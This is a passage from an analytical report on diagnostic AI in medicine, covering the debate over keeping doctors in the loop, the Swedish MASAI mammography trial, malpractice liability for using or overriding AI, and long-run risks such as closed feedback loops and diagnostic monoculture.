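Reviewers also get less practice at finding mistakes as the machine improves. A doctor reviewing a machine that is 90 per cent accurate meets an average of one error in every ten cases, compared with one in every thousand at 99.9 per cent. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality warns that human reviewers are not always as effective and consistent as assumed.

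### The case against review

*Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, published in the journal *JAMA* in August 2026, used these findings to make a general argument against keeping doctors in the loop. Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla wrote the article. Emanuel, a bioethicist who once advised the White House on health policy, and Baker-Butler, a research fellow, are both at the University of Pennsylvania. The Khoslas have a commercial interest in the answer, because Vinod Khosla has invested in OpenAI and in Curai Health, an online primary care company, and Neal Khosla is Curai's chief executive.

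Emanuel and colleagues claim that AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at five tasks: gathering information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines and managing chronic disease. They expect the gap to widen, because AI is improving while doctors who rely on it may lose skill. They cite the 2024 meta-analysis and the review of 52 clinical studies as evidence that, once AI alone is consistently better, adding a doctor makes the results worse. They conclude that keeping people in or on the loop to correct AI's errors "is likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance". They expect autonomous AI to be ready for "some, maybe many" medical workflows by 2030.

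Chess is a possible precedent for having doctors review a better machine's diagnoses. A computer beat the world champion in 1997, and for some years teams of people and computers played better than computers alone. By 2017, computers no longer gained anything from human partners.

Emanuel argued in an interview with Southwick (*Ezekiel Emanuel*, 2026) that if AI is right 99.9 per cent of the time, a doctor who corrects it is more likely to introduce an error than to remove one. By the formula, a doctor who caught 30 per cent of such a machine's errors would improve its accuracy only if they overturned fewer than about 3 in 10,000 of its correct answers. But the machines in the main diagnostic studies were far less accurate than that on difficult cases, and a reviewer has much more room to help when the machine is right 60 or 80 per cent of the time.

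The evidence for the five tasks is also weaker than the article's conclusion suggests. Nearly all of it comes from written cases and simulated patients, as Emanuel and colleagues acknowledge. For difficult cases, they rely on the comparisons in which doctors could not look anything up. One of their better examples is a 2023 randomised trial with real patients. People with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. But the trial did not test whether a doctor's review would have made the AI's dosing worse.

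Little evidence supports moving doctors from "in the loop" to "on the loop". In nearly all the experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis, a person decided every case, so the results provide little evidence about people who monitor a machine and step in occasionally. Emanuel and colleagues also make an exception for radiology because AI alone has not reliably beaten radiologists, according to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026). Radiology is the specialty where the dispute over removing doctors is most advanced.

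### The replies

In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji argues that doing better on measurable steps does not always produce better care. He draws this lesson from decades of efforts to improve hospital quality, in which some popular measures turned out to have little connection with patients' health. He also cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, where clinicians used a language model as an adviser. The model improved the records of diagnoses and treatment plans, but treatment failed just as often as without it.

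The Kenyan trial supports Ranji's general point, but it leaves open whether AI alone would have done better, because clinicians still made the decisions and may have ignored good advice. Only a trial with a third group, treated by AI alone, could settle this. Eric Topol, another physician, similarly objected that the claim "remains unproven" without evidence from real practice. Emanuel agrees that such trials are needed and blames their absence on the lack of rules for liability, regulation and payment.

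Other critics argue that doctors do more than diagnose. Robert Wachter, a physician, had predicted that care by AI alone would be medicine's "economy class", a prediction the *JAMA* article attacked. In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026), Wachter accepts that AI will learn to make sense of messy real cases, which many doctors had thought only people could do. But he thinks Emanuel and colleagues neglect what else doctors bring to patients and how long patients will go on valuing it. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, told Axios that practicing medicine involves more than performing a diagnostic test (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026).

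Parsons and Rodman, physicians at the University of Virginia and Harvard, argue in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* that a doctor should remain accountable for treatment even if AI diagnoses better. They say someone has to weigh the patient's circumstances, accept risk and take responsibility for the outcome, according to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026).

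These are good reasons to have a doctor discuss the diagnosis and choose the treatment with the patient, but much weaker reasons to let the doctor overrule the machine on what a scan shows. A rule could require the conversation without requiring the doctor to approve the diagnosis.

### Better ways to combine them

Most of the evidence against review comes from one arrangement, in which a person sees the machine's answer and then decides, and other arrangements may work better.

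One option is to have the doctor commit to a diagnosis before seeing the machine's. This keeps the machine from influencing the doctor's first opinion and reveals where the two disagree. Suppose a scan either shows cancer or does not, the machine is right 90 per cent of the time, the doctor is right 80 per cent of the time, and their errors are unrelated. Both will be right on 72 per cent of scans and both wrong on 2 per cent. They will disagree on the other 26 per cent, and the machine will be right in about 69 per cent of those cases. Whoever settles the disagreements must therefore be right more often than that to improve on the machine alone. A third reader who is right 80 per cent of the time, even on the disputed scans, would raise overall accuracy to about 93 per cent.

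Readers often misread the same scans, which reduces the gain. In the British experiment the human reader's opinion was also independent of the program's, and the arbitrators still overruled many of the program's correct recalls. A doctor who commits to an opinion before seeing the machine's is protected from its influence, but someone must still know when to prefer the doctor's opinion. Liu and colleagues' review indirectly supports continuing to use that opinion, because teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when clinicians and the AI worked in sequence.

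Another arrangement is for the machine to refer only the cases it is unsure of. Rajpurkar proposes this for radiology, having found that AI's help was most useful when the AI was confident and the doctor was not, and that uncertain advice did harm. The formula shows why it could work. Take the doctor from the first table again, with a machine that is right 90 per cent of the time overall but much less often on a fifth of its cases:

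| | Cases | Correct with no review | Correct if the doctor reviews all | Correct if the doctor reviews only uncertain cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine confident | 800 | 776 | 744 | 776 |
| Machine uncertain | 200 | 124 | 141 | 141 |
| Total | 1,000 | 900 | 885 | 917 |

The doctor raises the machine's accuracy by reviewing only the fifth of cases where its confidence is lowest, whereas reviewing every case lowered it. However, 24 errors still reach patients unreviewed because the machine's confidence in those diagnoses was high. The arrangement depends on the machine's confidence being low when it is likely to be wrong, and a hospital would have to check that on its own patients.

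The machine may also refer a large share of cases to doctors. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* discusses a system for online urgent care that withheld its recommendation in 21 per cent of cases, although the study covered only simple complaints.

A third possibility is to divide the work between doctor and machine, so that each does the part it is better at. Only 3 of the 106 experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis had fixed such a division in advance, and their average gain could have been due to chance. In the 2026 analysis, combinations that divided the work did significantly better than those that did not. But the studies differed in many other ways, so the division may not be the cause, and Vaccaro and colleagues call for experiments to test it.

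Doctors might also learn when to trust the machine if they found out who was right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only ten gave participants the correct answer after each case. When the AI explained its answers but participants never learned the correct ones, human and AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better, though that estimate was uncertain. This evidence is also correlational. Hospitals would struggle to provide this feedback, since a missed breast cancer may take years to appear and many urgent complaints never get a confirmed diagnosis.

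### The Swedish screening trial

The largest test of a selective arrangement on real patients is MASAI, a randomised trial within Sweden's breast screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it assigned 105,934 women either to standard reading by two radiologists without AI or to reading with AI. In the AI group, a program scored each scan's cancer risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, as AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* explains. The program also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

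Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results:

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists with AI found a larger share of the cancers (p = 0.031) and raised no more false alarms. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that they had 44 per cent less reading to do and detected 29 per cent more cancers.

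The rate of interval cancers was 12 per cent lower with AI, but this result is less certain than AusDoc's headline suggests. The difference could be chance (p = 0.41), and the data are compatible with anything from a 35 per cent fall to an 18 per cent rise. The trial aimed to rule out a rise of more than 20 per cent, and it did. Interval cancers matter because they were not found at screening, whereas an extra cancer found at screening might never have harmed the woman. The AI group had fewer large or invasive interval cancers, but Gommers and colleagues report those counts only as description.

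MASAI is good evidence that a screening service can replace the second radiologist with AI on most scans without finding fewer cancers. It does not establish whether the remaining radiologist improves on the program, because no group of women had their scans read by the program alone. The radiologists may have caught cancers that the program scored as low-risk, or dismissed cancers that it had marked. To find out, researchers would have to record the program's recall decision for every woman, follow the women for years, and compare the program's decisions with the radiologists' decisions.

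## What would malpractice law do if left as it is?

If nobody changes malpractice law, it will probably require doctors to use a clearly better machine, but only once professional bodies recommend the machine or most of the specialty has adopted it. Experiments with mock jurors suggest the law already gives doctors a reason not to dismiss a machine's alarm. A doctor who simply accepts the machine's answers can still lose a lawsuit.

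### From custom to reasonable care

In most trades, a court decides for itself how careful people should have been. In a famous American case, *The T.J. Hooper*, a tugboat met a storm off the Atlantic coast in 1928 without a working radio to receive weather warnings. Coastal tugs had no general custom of carrying one. Judge Learned Hand nevertheless ruled in 1932 that the lack of a radio was negligent, because radios were not expensive and a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

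Doctors used to have more protection from malpractice suits, as Froomkin and colleagues explain. A doctor could answer a lawsuit by showing that other doctors customarily did the same thing. Under the locality rule, the comparison covered only doctors in the same or a similar community. In 1880, for example, a Massachusetts court held that a small-town surgeon did not need the skill of eminent surgeons in large cities. Doctors were also reluctant to testify against their colleagues, which made it hard for patients to prove a case.

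The locality rule now survives mainly for general practitioners. Medical training has become much the same everywhere, and courts compare a specialist with others across the country. A rural hospital therefore could not defend itself by saying that nearby hospitals also read scans without AI. It would also struggle to blame a lack of equipment, because a diagnostic program can run on a distant computer.

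Courts have moved away from custom more slowly. In 2000 the legal scholar Philip Peters counted a dozen states that had expressly stopped deferring to medical custom, and nine more that judged doctors by what a reasonable physician would do. By 2009 almost half the states had a reasonable-care standard. Yet many modern decisions still apply the custom test, according to Peters (2024), including one by the Nebraska Supreme Court in 2018.

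Under a custom test, a hospital that reads scans without AI is legally safe until most others use it. The first hospitals to rely on a program take the legal risk because they depart from custom. Under a reasonable-care test, a patient can argue that the whole specialty is out of date. The choice of test seems to affect what doctors do. Froomkin and colleagues cite research showing that when states replaced custom with a national standard of reasonable care, their rates of adopting medical innovations moved towards the national average.

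In May 2024 the American Law Institute, a private body whose "restatements" summarise the law for judges, approved its first restatement of malpractice law. Under section 5, the test is what a reasonable physician would do, and custom is evidence but not decisive, according to UNLV's *The Custom-Based Standard of Care*. The profession's opinion still carries weight, because the standard is the care, skill and knowledge "regarded as competent among similar medical providers", as quoted in Healthcare Perspectives Blog's *A New Standard of Care for Medical Liability* (2025). A patient would therefore need evidence that competent doctors consider the machine part of good care, and an accuracy study alone might not provide it.

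Markus, who summarises the restatement for emergency doctors, adds that a doctor who follows appropriate guidelines meets the standard, while ignoring them does not by itself prove negligence. Courts should also consider what resources the doctor had. The restatement binds no state until its courts or legislature adopt it. Aaron, Robertson and King expect many courts to keep relying heavily on prevailing practice for now (*A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice*, 2025).

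### The negligence test in numbers

In another case about boats, *Carroll Towing* (1947), Hand expressed the idea of reasonable care as a formula. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *L* is the size of the loss and *P* is the amount by which the precaution lowers the chance of that loss.

Suppose having a program read a scan costs $20 and cuts the chance of a $500,000 loss by 0.1 percentage points, or 1 in 1,000. The expected benefit is $500, or 25 times the cost. A hospital that skipped the reading to save $20 would look negligent. The reading would still be worth its price if it cut the chance of the loss by only 1 in 25,000.

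A fuller calculation would include the cost of false alarms. Google's mammography program raised about 90 more false alarms per 10,000 women than the first human reader. If each one cost $1,000 in tests and worry, this would add $9 per woman to the program's cost and would not change the result.

The formula that led the hospital to buy the program can also allow it to drop the doctor. Suppose that the hospital already has the program, that a radiologist's review costs $30, and that the review cuts the chance of the same loss by a further 1 in 50,000. The review's expected benefit is only $10, so omitting it is not negligent. If the radiologist overturns more right answers than wrong ones, the review does harm as well as costing money.

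The calculation covers only the patient in the case. If hospitals stop employing radiologists and too few experts remain to train the next machine, other patients will be worse off years later, but the court would not count that harm. This is the main reason to doubt that malpractice law alone will produce the right number of specialists.

A patient must also prove causation. The readers of a woman's scan might miss a cancer that then appears between screening rounds. Google's program flagged a quarter of such cancers, so without further evidence it would probably have missed hers too. An expert could run the program on her old scan, but Froomkin and colleagues point out that she would need the system exactly as it was at the time, including the data it relied on. Some states also compensate patients for losing a chance of a better outcome, and The ALI Adviser's *Torts* shows that the restatement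 has a separate section on "lost chance".

### How quickly the standard has changed before

X-rays are a common example of a technology that soon became obligatory. Froomkin and colleagues quote a historical account that says courts required them for fractures "very quickly after the technology was introduced". The cases they cite suggest a slower change:

- In 1910, 15 years after the discovery of X-rays, a Washington court heard that doctors used them only "as a matter of extreme care". It held that failing to take one was not grounds for a directed verdict, in which the judge decides a case without leaving it to the jury.
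- In 1928 an Oregon court accepted that failing to x-ray an injured eye could be enough to support a malpractice claim.
- By 1961 the duty to x-ray injuries was clearly established.

Other courts may have moved faster, but on this evidence the change took decades. The automated defibrillator, which restarts a heart with an electric shock, took about ten years to gain acceptance. Medical journals first described its clinical use in the late 1970s, and it became the standard for first responders in 1988, when an American Heart Association working group endorsed it. By then, studies had shown that it helped patients survive.

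Courts seldom require more of doctors than the profession does. The exception is *Helling v. Carey* (1974), in which a patient sued her ophthalmologists for not testing her for glaucoma. Ophthalmologists did not routinely test people under 40, but the Supreme Court of Washington held the doctors negligent because the test was cheap and could prevent severe damage. This is Hand's reasoning applied to medicine, and a court that followed it might require doctors to use a diagnostic program on the strength of good clinical trials alone. Froomkin and colleagues call the decision a harbinger of things to come, but it drew heavy criticism and no other court followed it directly, so it is weak support for a prediction about courts across the country.

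Courts can also treat a technology as necessary too early. Electronic fetal monitoring records a baby's heartbeat during labour. Early studies suggested that it would halve deaths during labour, intellectual disability and cerebral palsy, and hospitals came to use it in about 85 per cent of American births. Later studies cast doubt on these benefits, but courts continued to treat monitoring as necessary in malpractice cases. A hospital that stopped using it would have risked lawsuits even if the new evidence supported its decision.

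Diagnostic AI could follow the same course, because most of the evidence for it measures accuracy rather than patients' health. If courts required a program before anyone had shown that it helps patients, hospitals might find it legally risky to stop using it.

### Does better accuracy create a duty?

Berz, writing on English law, argues that it does not. The English standard of care comes from two cases. Under *Bolam* (1957), a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what the doctor did. *Bolitho* (1997) added that this opinion must have a logical basis, which lets a judge reject an outdated consensus. English courts have already used *Bolitho* to question doctors who did not use available diagnostic technology when a small risk of serious harm made the omission indefensible. English law could therefore recognize a duty to use AI, and the dispute is over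 what would trigger it.

Berz gives several reasons why a better average is not enough. A program that beats the average doctor may not beat a particular doctor on a particular patient. Doctors usually cannot tell whether the training data resembled their own patients, and a regulator's approval of an AI device gives them less assurance than approval of a drug does. Berz cites research in which AI models used in hospitals missed up to two thirds of critical injuries. A program can also improve the average while doing worse for a minority, such as people with rare diseases. Hand's formula is of little use in such a case because nobody knows *P* for that patient.

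On this account, doctors have a duty to use a program only after a regulator has approved it, a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) has endorsed it, and doctors have information about its purpose, data and limits. A doctor who then declines to use it must explain why. Good explanations would be that the program was unavailable, it was not designed for patients like this one, or the patient refused. Mere unease would not be enough. Berz adds that doctors have a duty to *follow* a particular result only if they can also understand, in clinical terms, why the program produced it.

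The argument about unfamiliar patients and weak validation is strong. The comparison with the individual doctor is less convincing, because negligence law normally measures a doctor against an ordinary competent one, as Berz accepts. A radiologist's unusual talent might show that the program would not have helped, but it would be a poor excuse for refusing a program that every competent colleague uses. Requiring an explanation also seems too strict. Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly how they work, because trials have shown that they are effective. Sufficiently good trials might justify relying on an unexplained diagnosis too.

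Berz also leaves out generative AI. The article therefore does not cover large language models, which have the largest measured leads over doctors.

In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce stated that professionals can fall below the standard of care by failing to use AI, according to *What To Know As Legal Duty To Consider AI Takes Shape* (Frank and Costa, 2026). This is compatible with Berz's view, since failing to use AI can be negligent in some cases without being negligent in every case where the machine performs better on average.

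American experts also expect professional guidelines to be the turning point. Brian Anderson, who heads the non-profit Coalition for Health AI, told Bloomberg Tax that patients will be able to sue over a failure to use AI once professional groups write its use into their guidelines (*Medical Pros Risk Malpractice Suits by Avoiding AI Innovation*). David Simon, a law professor at Northeastern University, expects the standard to change "gradually, in fits and starts" and at different speeds in different specialties (Medical Economics, 2025). The defibrillator became standard in a similar way. Froomkin and colleagues are probably right about the direction of change, but they give statistics too much weight relative to professional endorsement.

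### Overriding the machine

If a doctor overrides the machine and is wrong, the patient's lawyer can show the jury that the hospital had the correct diagnosis and the doctor rejected it. Froomkin and colleagues call this "a terrible malpractice risk" when the machine is significantly more likely to be right. Even a doctor who overrode the machine sensibly and seldom would face this risk, because correct overrides rarely lead to lawsuits and courts therefore see mostly the failures.

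Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a test of this with more than 1,300 members of the public. They read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a chest abnormality, and decided whether the radiologist was liable. The versions differed in what the AI had found and whether participants learned how often it was wrong. The figures for the brain bleed come from Brown and from AZmed's *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, a company blog:

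| What the mock jurors read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI was involved | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and jurors learned how often its all-clears are wrong | about 33% |
| AI found the bleed | 73% |
| AI found it, and jurors learned that half its alarms are false | 49% |

The radiologist looked much worse for disagreeing with a correct AI than for missing the bleed with no AI. In the chest case, where the radiologist missed a cancer, AZmed reports that 79 per cent sided against the radiologist when the AI had found it and 64 per cent when it had not.

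Telling people about false alarms removed the extra blame. A radiologist could often use this defence even against a very good screening program, because most of the women any reader recalls are healthy. In the earlier table based on the British figures, about 86 per cent of the Google program's alarms were false. The defence would be much weaker against a machine whose alarms were nearly always right.

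How a hospital organises the work can also affect liability. Penn State Health News' *How AI integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) reports an experiment in which 282 people judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed that AI had flagged. Nearly 75 per cent found a breach of duty when the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, compared with 53 per cent when the radiologist had also read it beforehand. A first reading without AI thus offers some legal protection as well as an independent opinion, but the hospital must pay for the extra time. AJMC (2026) notes that the experiment did not test whether a double reading would also help when the AI misses the abnormality.

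For treatment, the penalty for disagreeing depends on what the machine recommended. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave Americans a case in which a doctor consulted an AI about a chemotherapy dose. The AI recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient came to harm in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in the US and extended it to Germany, where courts rely heavily on medical experts whom they appoint themselves. Higher ratings are better for the doctor:

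| | US public, 2020 | US public, 2023 | German public | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted standard dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Rejected standard dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Accepted unusual dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Rejected unusual dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

When the AI recommended the standard dose, all four groups judged a doctor more harshly for rejecting the advice than for accepting it. A doctor who rejected it had departed from both the AI's advice and ordinary practice, so the result cannot be attributed to the AI alone. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, the newer study found no meaningful difference in how harshly doctors were judged for accepting or rejecting it. Ordinary practice therefore remains a fairly good defence for a doctor who rejects a machine's advice about treatment.

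Among Americans, the penalty for rejecting standard advice was 1.90 points in the first study and 0.71 in the second, three years later. The two studies recruited people through different online panels, so the difference may not reflect a change in public opinion. Neither study had participants hear opposing expert witnesses or deliberate as a jury.

These experiments support the claim that malpractice law discourages doctors from overriding the machine, at least when it has found something. The pressure is weaker when the machine has cleared a scan. A radiologist who then orders more tests runs little risk of missing a disease, and missed diagnoses are the errors most likely to lead to malpractice claims in radiology. Grayson Baird, who co-authored the radiology experiments, told Penn State Health News, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." Baird expects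 this to cause patients anxiety and lead to unnecessary tests. But some patients would benefit. A stronger fear of lawsuits might have stopped some readers in the British arbitration experiment from overruling the program's correct recalls.

### Following the machine

Agreeing with the machine gave the doctor little protection in the brain-bleed experiment. Half the participants blamed the radiologist when the AI had also missed the bleed, only slightly fewer than when there was no AI.

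A doctor who follows a machine's diagnosis could be negligent on several grounds. Froomkin and colleagues say that accepting a ludicrous diagnosis could be negligent, perhaps grossly so, even after the machine has become the standard of care. A doctor who believes the machine is wrong has a duty to step in. Berz adds that a doctor may be negligent for using a program outside its intended purpose, relying on it for a group of patients it hasn't been tested on, or ignoring other evidence that contradicts it. If the patient's life is at stake and the program gives no discernible reason for its answer, the doctor may have to investigate further.

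A doctor can therefore be blamed for trusting the machine too much or too little, and may not know which until the patient comes to harm. *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) reports interviews with ten physicians, all of whom worried that relying on AI without thinking critically could count as negligence. One also worried about having to record whether they had accepted or rejected its advice, since the record might later become evidence.

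Keeping no record could be worse. English courts may draw conclusions against a party that failed to keep evidence it had a duty to keep. In one case, the court viewed a worker's evidence more favourably because the employer had not carried out compulsory noise assessments. Berz thinks courts could treat a hospital the same way if it did not record what its AI recommended and how the doctor responded.

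A patient may also sue the doctor even when the program caused the error. *Explainability matters* (2025) points out that proving the program was defective can be so hard that the patient seeks compensation from the doctor or hospital instead. Froomkin and colleagues compare the doctor to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the impact of a crash. Heavier caseloads make doctors' reviews less careful but probably don't change their liability.

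Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, says that the safest course for now is to use AI to confirm one's own judgment, though jurors may come to see following the AI as reasonable (Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025)). This is sensible advice for an individual doctor, but it would limit what patients gain from a machine that is better at diagnosis. Price objects more generally in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026) that placing final responsibility on the physician poorly reflects modern medicine, and points to growing evidence that doctors are badly prepared to check whether an AI system is working safely.

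### When no doctor takes part

When a machine alone diagnoses a patient, the patient has no reviewing doctor to sue. Unless a licensing law provides otherwise, the patient's case would depend mainly on product liability, the law on defective products, and on any negligence by the hospital in choosing or supervising the program.

Product liability can be easier for patients. For some defects the maker is strictly liable, meaning the patient must prove the defect and the injury but not carelessness. However, Froomkin and colleagues list several difficulties. A court would have to decide whether a diagnostic program is a product or a service, to which different rules may apply. It would also have to decide what kind of defect the program had, and lawyers disagree about what a patient must prove when the defect is in the design.

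A wrong diagnosis is not enough to prove a defect, because every diagnostic program makes some errors. Google's program missed nearly half the cancers in its study and still outperformed the first human reader. A woman whose cancer it missed would need evidence of more than an ordinary miss, such as a fault that a better design would have avoided. The maker might reply that hospitals buy such programs because they do not reason like doctors, so a surprising answer is not in itself a defect. Responsibility may also be split among the developer, any company that adapted the program, and the hospital that installed it.

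Jurors may not shift the blame to companies either. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) reports an experiment in which 199 Americans divided the fault for two non-medical incidents involving generative AI. A third of the participants assigned some fault to the AI system. After learning that an AI system cannot legally bear fault, they often moved that share to its user or to the victim. If jurors did the same in medical cases, some patients would receive less compensation.

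The threat of liability may still improve the machines. In the mathematical model in *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026), higher liability leads the AI company to invest more in accuracy. But raising liability does not necessarily make doctors use AI more wisely. In the model, they may use it too little when liability is moderate, because they fear lawsuits, and too much when liability is high, because they expect the AI to be more accurate.

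### How much of the 2019 prediction has come true?

The central prediction, that courts will require doctors to use a superior machine, has hardly been tested. Tacconelli and colleagues used imaginary cases partly because there were too few real negligence cases involving medical AI to study. According to Penn State Health News, most malpractice claims end in a private settlement and the rest can take years. A duty to use AI could therefore influence settlements well before a court announces it.

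The prediction also applied only to demonstrably superior machines, and few have met that test in ordinary care. The lack of a landmark judgment by late 2026 is therefore not evidence that the prediction is wrong, but it does count against the idea that the change would be quick and easy. Froomkin and colleagues thought that hospitals could adopt AI with little trouble because it is a service rather than a machine to install. But Berz reports that official guidance for the NHS lists 29 compliance steps for introducing AI, 20 of them legally required.

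Froomkin and colleagues expected every insurer and hospital to require AI "in a fairly short time" once it was better than doctors at diagnosis. Insurers could act before a court ruled, by raising premiums or attaching conditions to policies. Tacconelli and colleagues likewise expect malpractice law to affect doctors partly through insurers' risk management. These predictions are plausible, but they are not evidence that insurers have begun to put such pressure on doctors.

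The prediction about overriding has the best support, though it was somewhat overstated. Mock jurors punish a radiologist who rejects a correct alarm, but much less if they learn about the machine's errors or if the radiologist has read the scan independently. Hospitals can arrange both without a change in the law.

The first clear test of a duty to use AI may come when a major professional body recommends a diagnostic program and a clinic ignores the recommendation. The Supreme Court of Washington overruled the profession's own standard of care in *Helling*, but a patient who sued this clinic would not have to ask the court to do that.

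## What could be lost if human diagnosticians disappear?

A malpractice court considers only the patient in the case, whereas the long-run argument for keeping doctors is mostly about people who have not fallen ill yet. Froomkin and colleagues predict that training data and oversight will deteriorate once hospitals stop employing human diagnosticians, and this prediction needs four premises:

1. Better machines need new labels from human experts, above all when hospitals start using new kinds of scanner.
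2. Experts become skilled, and stay skilled, by diagnosing patients.
3. Machines take over that work, so fewer doctors do it.
4. Nothing else can replace the experts' labels or reveal the machines' errors in time.

The first premise is weaker than it was in 2019, because developers need fewer specially made labels. The second is plausible, though findings conflict on whether doctors who work with AI lose skill. As of late 2026, the third is false for American radiology, where employers cannot find enough radiologists. The fourth holds mainly where no biopsy or later event shows what was wrong with the patient.

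### Why a new scanner needs new labels

Suppose a manufacturer invents a scanner that takes sharper images. A radiologist who could recognise a tumour on the old images can probably recognise it on the new ones, and may notice details that were invisible before. According to Froomkin and colleagues, the sharper image is "a completely new thing" to a machine, so developers need a new collection of labelled examples. They also need new labels when hospitals want to detect smaller tumours, or when researchers change their understanding of a disease.

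This overstates the difficulty when the new images are only sharper versions of a familiar kind, since developers can reduce them to the old resolution or adjust an existing program with a modest number of new examples. It is more accurate for a scanner that measures something different.

Sometimes an old machine can label images for a new one. A clinic could photograph the same patch of skin with an old camera and a new one, run the old program on the old photograph, and attach its diagnosis to the new photograph. With CT, scanning patients twice would expose many of them to extra radiation. If the old program missed a cancer, the new image would also be labeled "normal", even if it showed the cancer clearly. The new program would then learn to miss cancers that the new scanner was bought to find.

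Human experts can avoid this problem, but a health system gets their expertise largely as a by-product of routine work. Hospitals pay radiologists to read scans, and that practice makes the radiologists good enough to label training data. Economists call such an unpaid benefit to others a positive externality. A hospital that uses machines to read its scans has little reason to keep paying radiologists to develop this skill.

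### The closed loop

When a machine's future training data come mainly from its own decisions, those decisions can also determine what it later learns. Froomkin and colleagues give the example of a machine that always recommends a drug for a certain cancer, so nobody finds out whether radiation would have worked better.

Invented figures show how much could go unnoticed. Suppose 10,000 people a year develop this cancer, and a fifth of them have a genetic marker whose effect on treatment nobody has studied. The true recovery rates are:

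| | Patients a year | Recover with the drug | Recover with radiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the marker | 2,000 | 40% | 80% |
| Without the marker | 8,000 | 65% | 42.5% |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 60% | 50% |

The early trials compared only the overall rates, so the machine recommends the drug to everyone and 6,000 people recover each year. If the people with the marker had radiation instead, 6,800 would recover.

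Retraining the machine on its own results does not solve the problem. After a year it has 10,000 results for the drug and none for radiation. It can learn that patients with the marker do badly on the drug, but not that radiation would help them. It predicts that 60 per cent of patients will recover and 60 per cent do, so an auditor who compared the predictions with the results would find nothing wrong.

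Doctors who disagree with one another can break the loop. If one patient in twenty had a doctor who preferred radiation, about 100 people with the marker would receive it each year and about 80 would recover, twice the drug's recovery rate. Those doctors might choose radiation for their healthier patients, so the comparison would not be a fair trial, but such a large difference would be a good reason to run one.

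Froomkin and colleagues worry that nobody could be confident that a machine in a closed loop would stay good, and that it might stop improving. They do not claim that the loop must make it worse. They acknowledge that human medicine has a similar problem, because doctors cannot ethically leave people with deadly diseases untreated to create a control group. Doctors who all follow the same guideline also produce one-sided data. The loop therefore results from uniform treatment. A randomised trial can break it whether people or machines make the routine decisions, but someone must first suspect that the trial is worth running.

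### Delayed outcomes and changing data

A machine can learn from its mistakes only if it gets feedback on them. DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself, which worked because the rules determine who won each game. In diagnosis, a missed tumour may take years to become apparent, and some patients die of something else before it does.

A program's training can go out of date through *concept drift*, a change over time in the data or in how they relate to the right answer. Froomkin and colleagues point out that the risk is greatest when there is a long delay between a prediction and its result. Hospitals already see a similar problem when they move a program to a new site. Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025) reports that accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from a different hospital, partly because the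 equipment differs slightly.

Suppose a breast screening service replaces its scanners in January 2027 and its diagnostic software starts to miss more cancers. With a follow-up of 39 months, as in Google's mammography study, the service would not have full results for even the first women screened until April 2030. A few radiologists re-reading a sample of scans would make mistakes too, but they might notice the problem within weeks.

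### Diagnostic monoculture

When a whole specialty relies on one mechanised way of diagnosing, known as diagnostic monoculture, errors can be harder to discover even if the machine makes fewer of them. Suppose that a radiologist misses 20 per cent of cancers and a machine misses 10 per cent. If two radiologists' errors are unrelated, a patient with cancer who sees both has a 4 per cent chance that both miss it. A patient with cancer who goes to two hospitals with the same machine still has a 10 per cent chance of a missed diagnosis, because the second machine repeats the first one's error.

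In practice, radiologists' errors overlap, so the advantage of seeing two of them is smaller. In this example, the advantage disappears if the second radiologist misses half of the cancers the first one missed.

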